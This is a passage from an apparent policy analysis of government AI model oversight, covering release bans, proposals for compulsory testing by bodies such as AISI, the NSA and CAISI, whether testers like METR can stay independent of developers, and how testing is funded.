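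Trump has argued that existing powers are adequate, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The June ban showed that these powers can stop a release, but also that their use is unpredictable. Five Democratic senators complained about this in August and asked for a public framework set out in law, warning that sudden bans could push customers towards Chinese open models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block releases, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. This would be slower than an export ban, but developers would know the rules in advance.

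Making tests compulsory would not by itself give firms more information. AISI tests models submitted voluntarily and publishes results, whereas the NSA could keep the results of a compulsory review classified. A law meant to help firms protect themselves would also have to require a public summary, detailed enough to guide defenders but without instructions that would help attackers.

### Can the testers be independent and keep up?

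AISI relies on developers for access, so its staff have a reason to avoid antagonising them, even if nobody asks staff to soften a finding. Its critical study of Mythos 5 is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, but it is only one case, and the pressure would be hardest to see if it led AISI not to run a test.

Private testers have similar constraints. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that METR had investigated OpenAI's July incident at the company's invitation. Johnson reports that METR's researchers can publish some findings but that nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing others. Opening testing to universities and other companies, as Cantwell and Rounds propose, would make it harder for a developer to choose only friendly testers. Gottheimer doubts that outside testers can replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security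 clearances.

The committee's plan to separate AISI from the regulator would let AISI concentrate on measurement while another body made enforcement decisions. This could protect the quality of its judgement, but it would not fully protect its relationship with developers, who would know that a bad result might lead to a ban. The plan therefore depends on the legal right of access that the committee also recommends.

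Funding is a more immediate problem in the US. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. At $168 each, 1,000 runs like those of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $168,000, less than 2% of CAISI's budget. Hiring people who can build new tests and interpret the results costs more.

Compulsory testing could fail for lack of staff. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer may deploy its model if the government does not finish the review on time. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but if the NSA had too few testers, a dangerous model could be released without a completed review.
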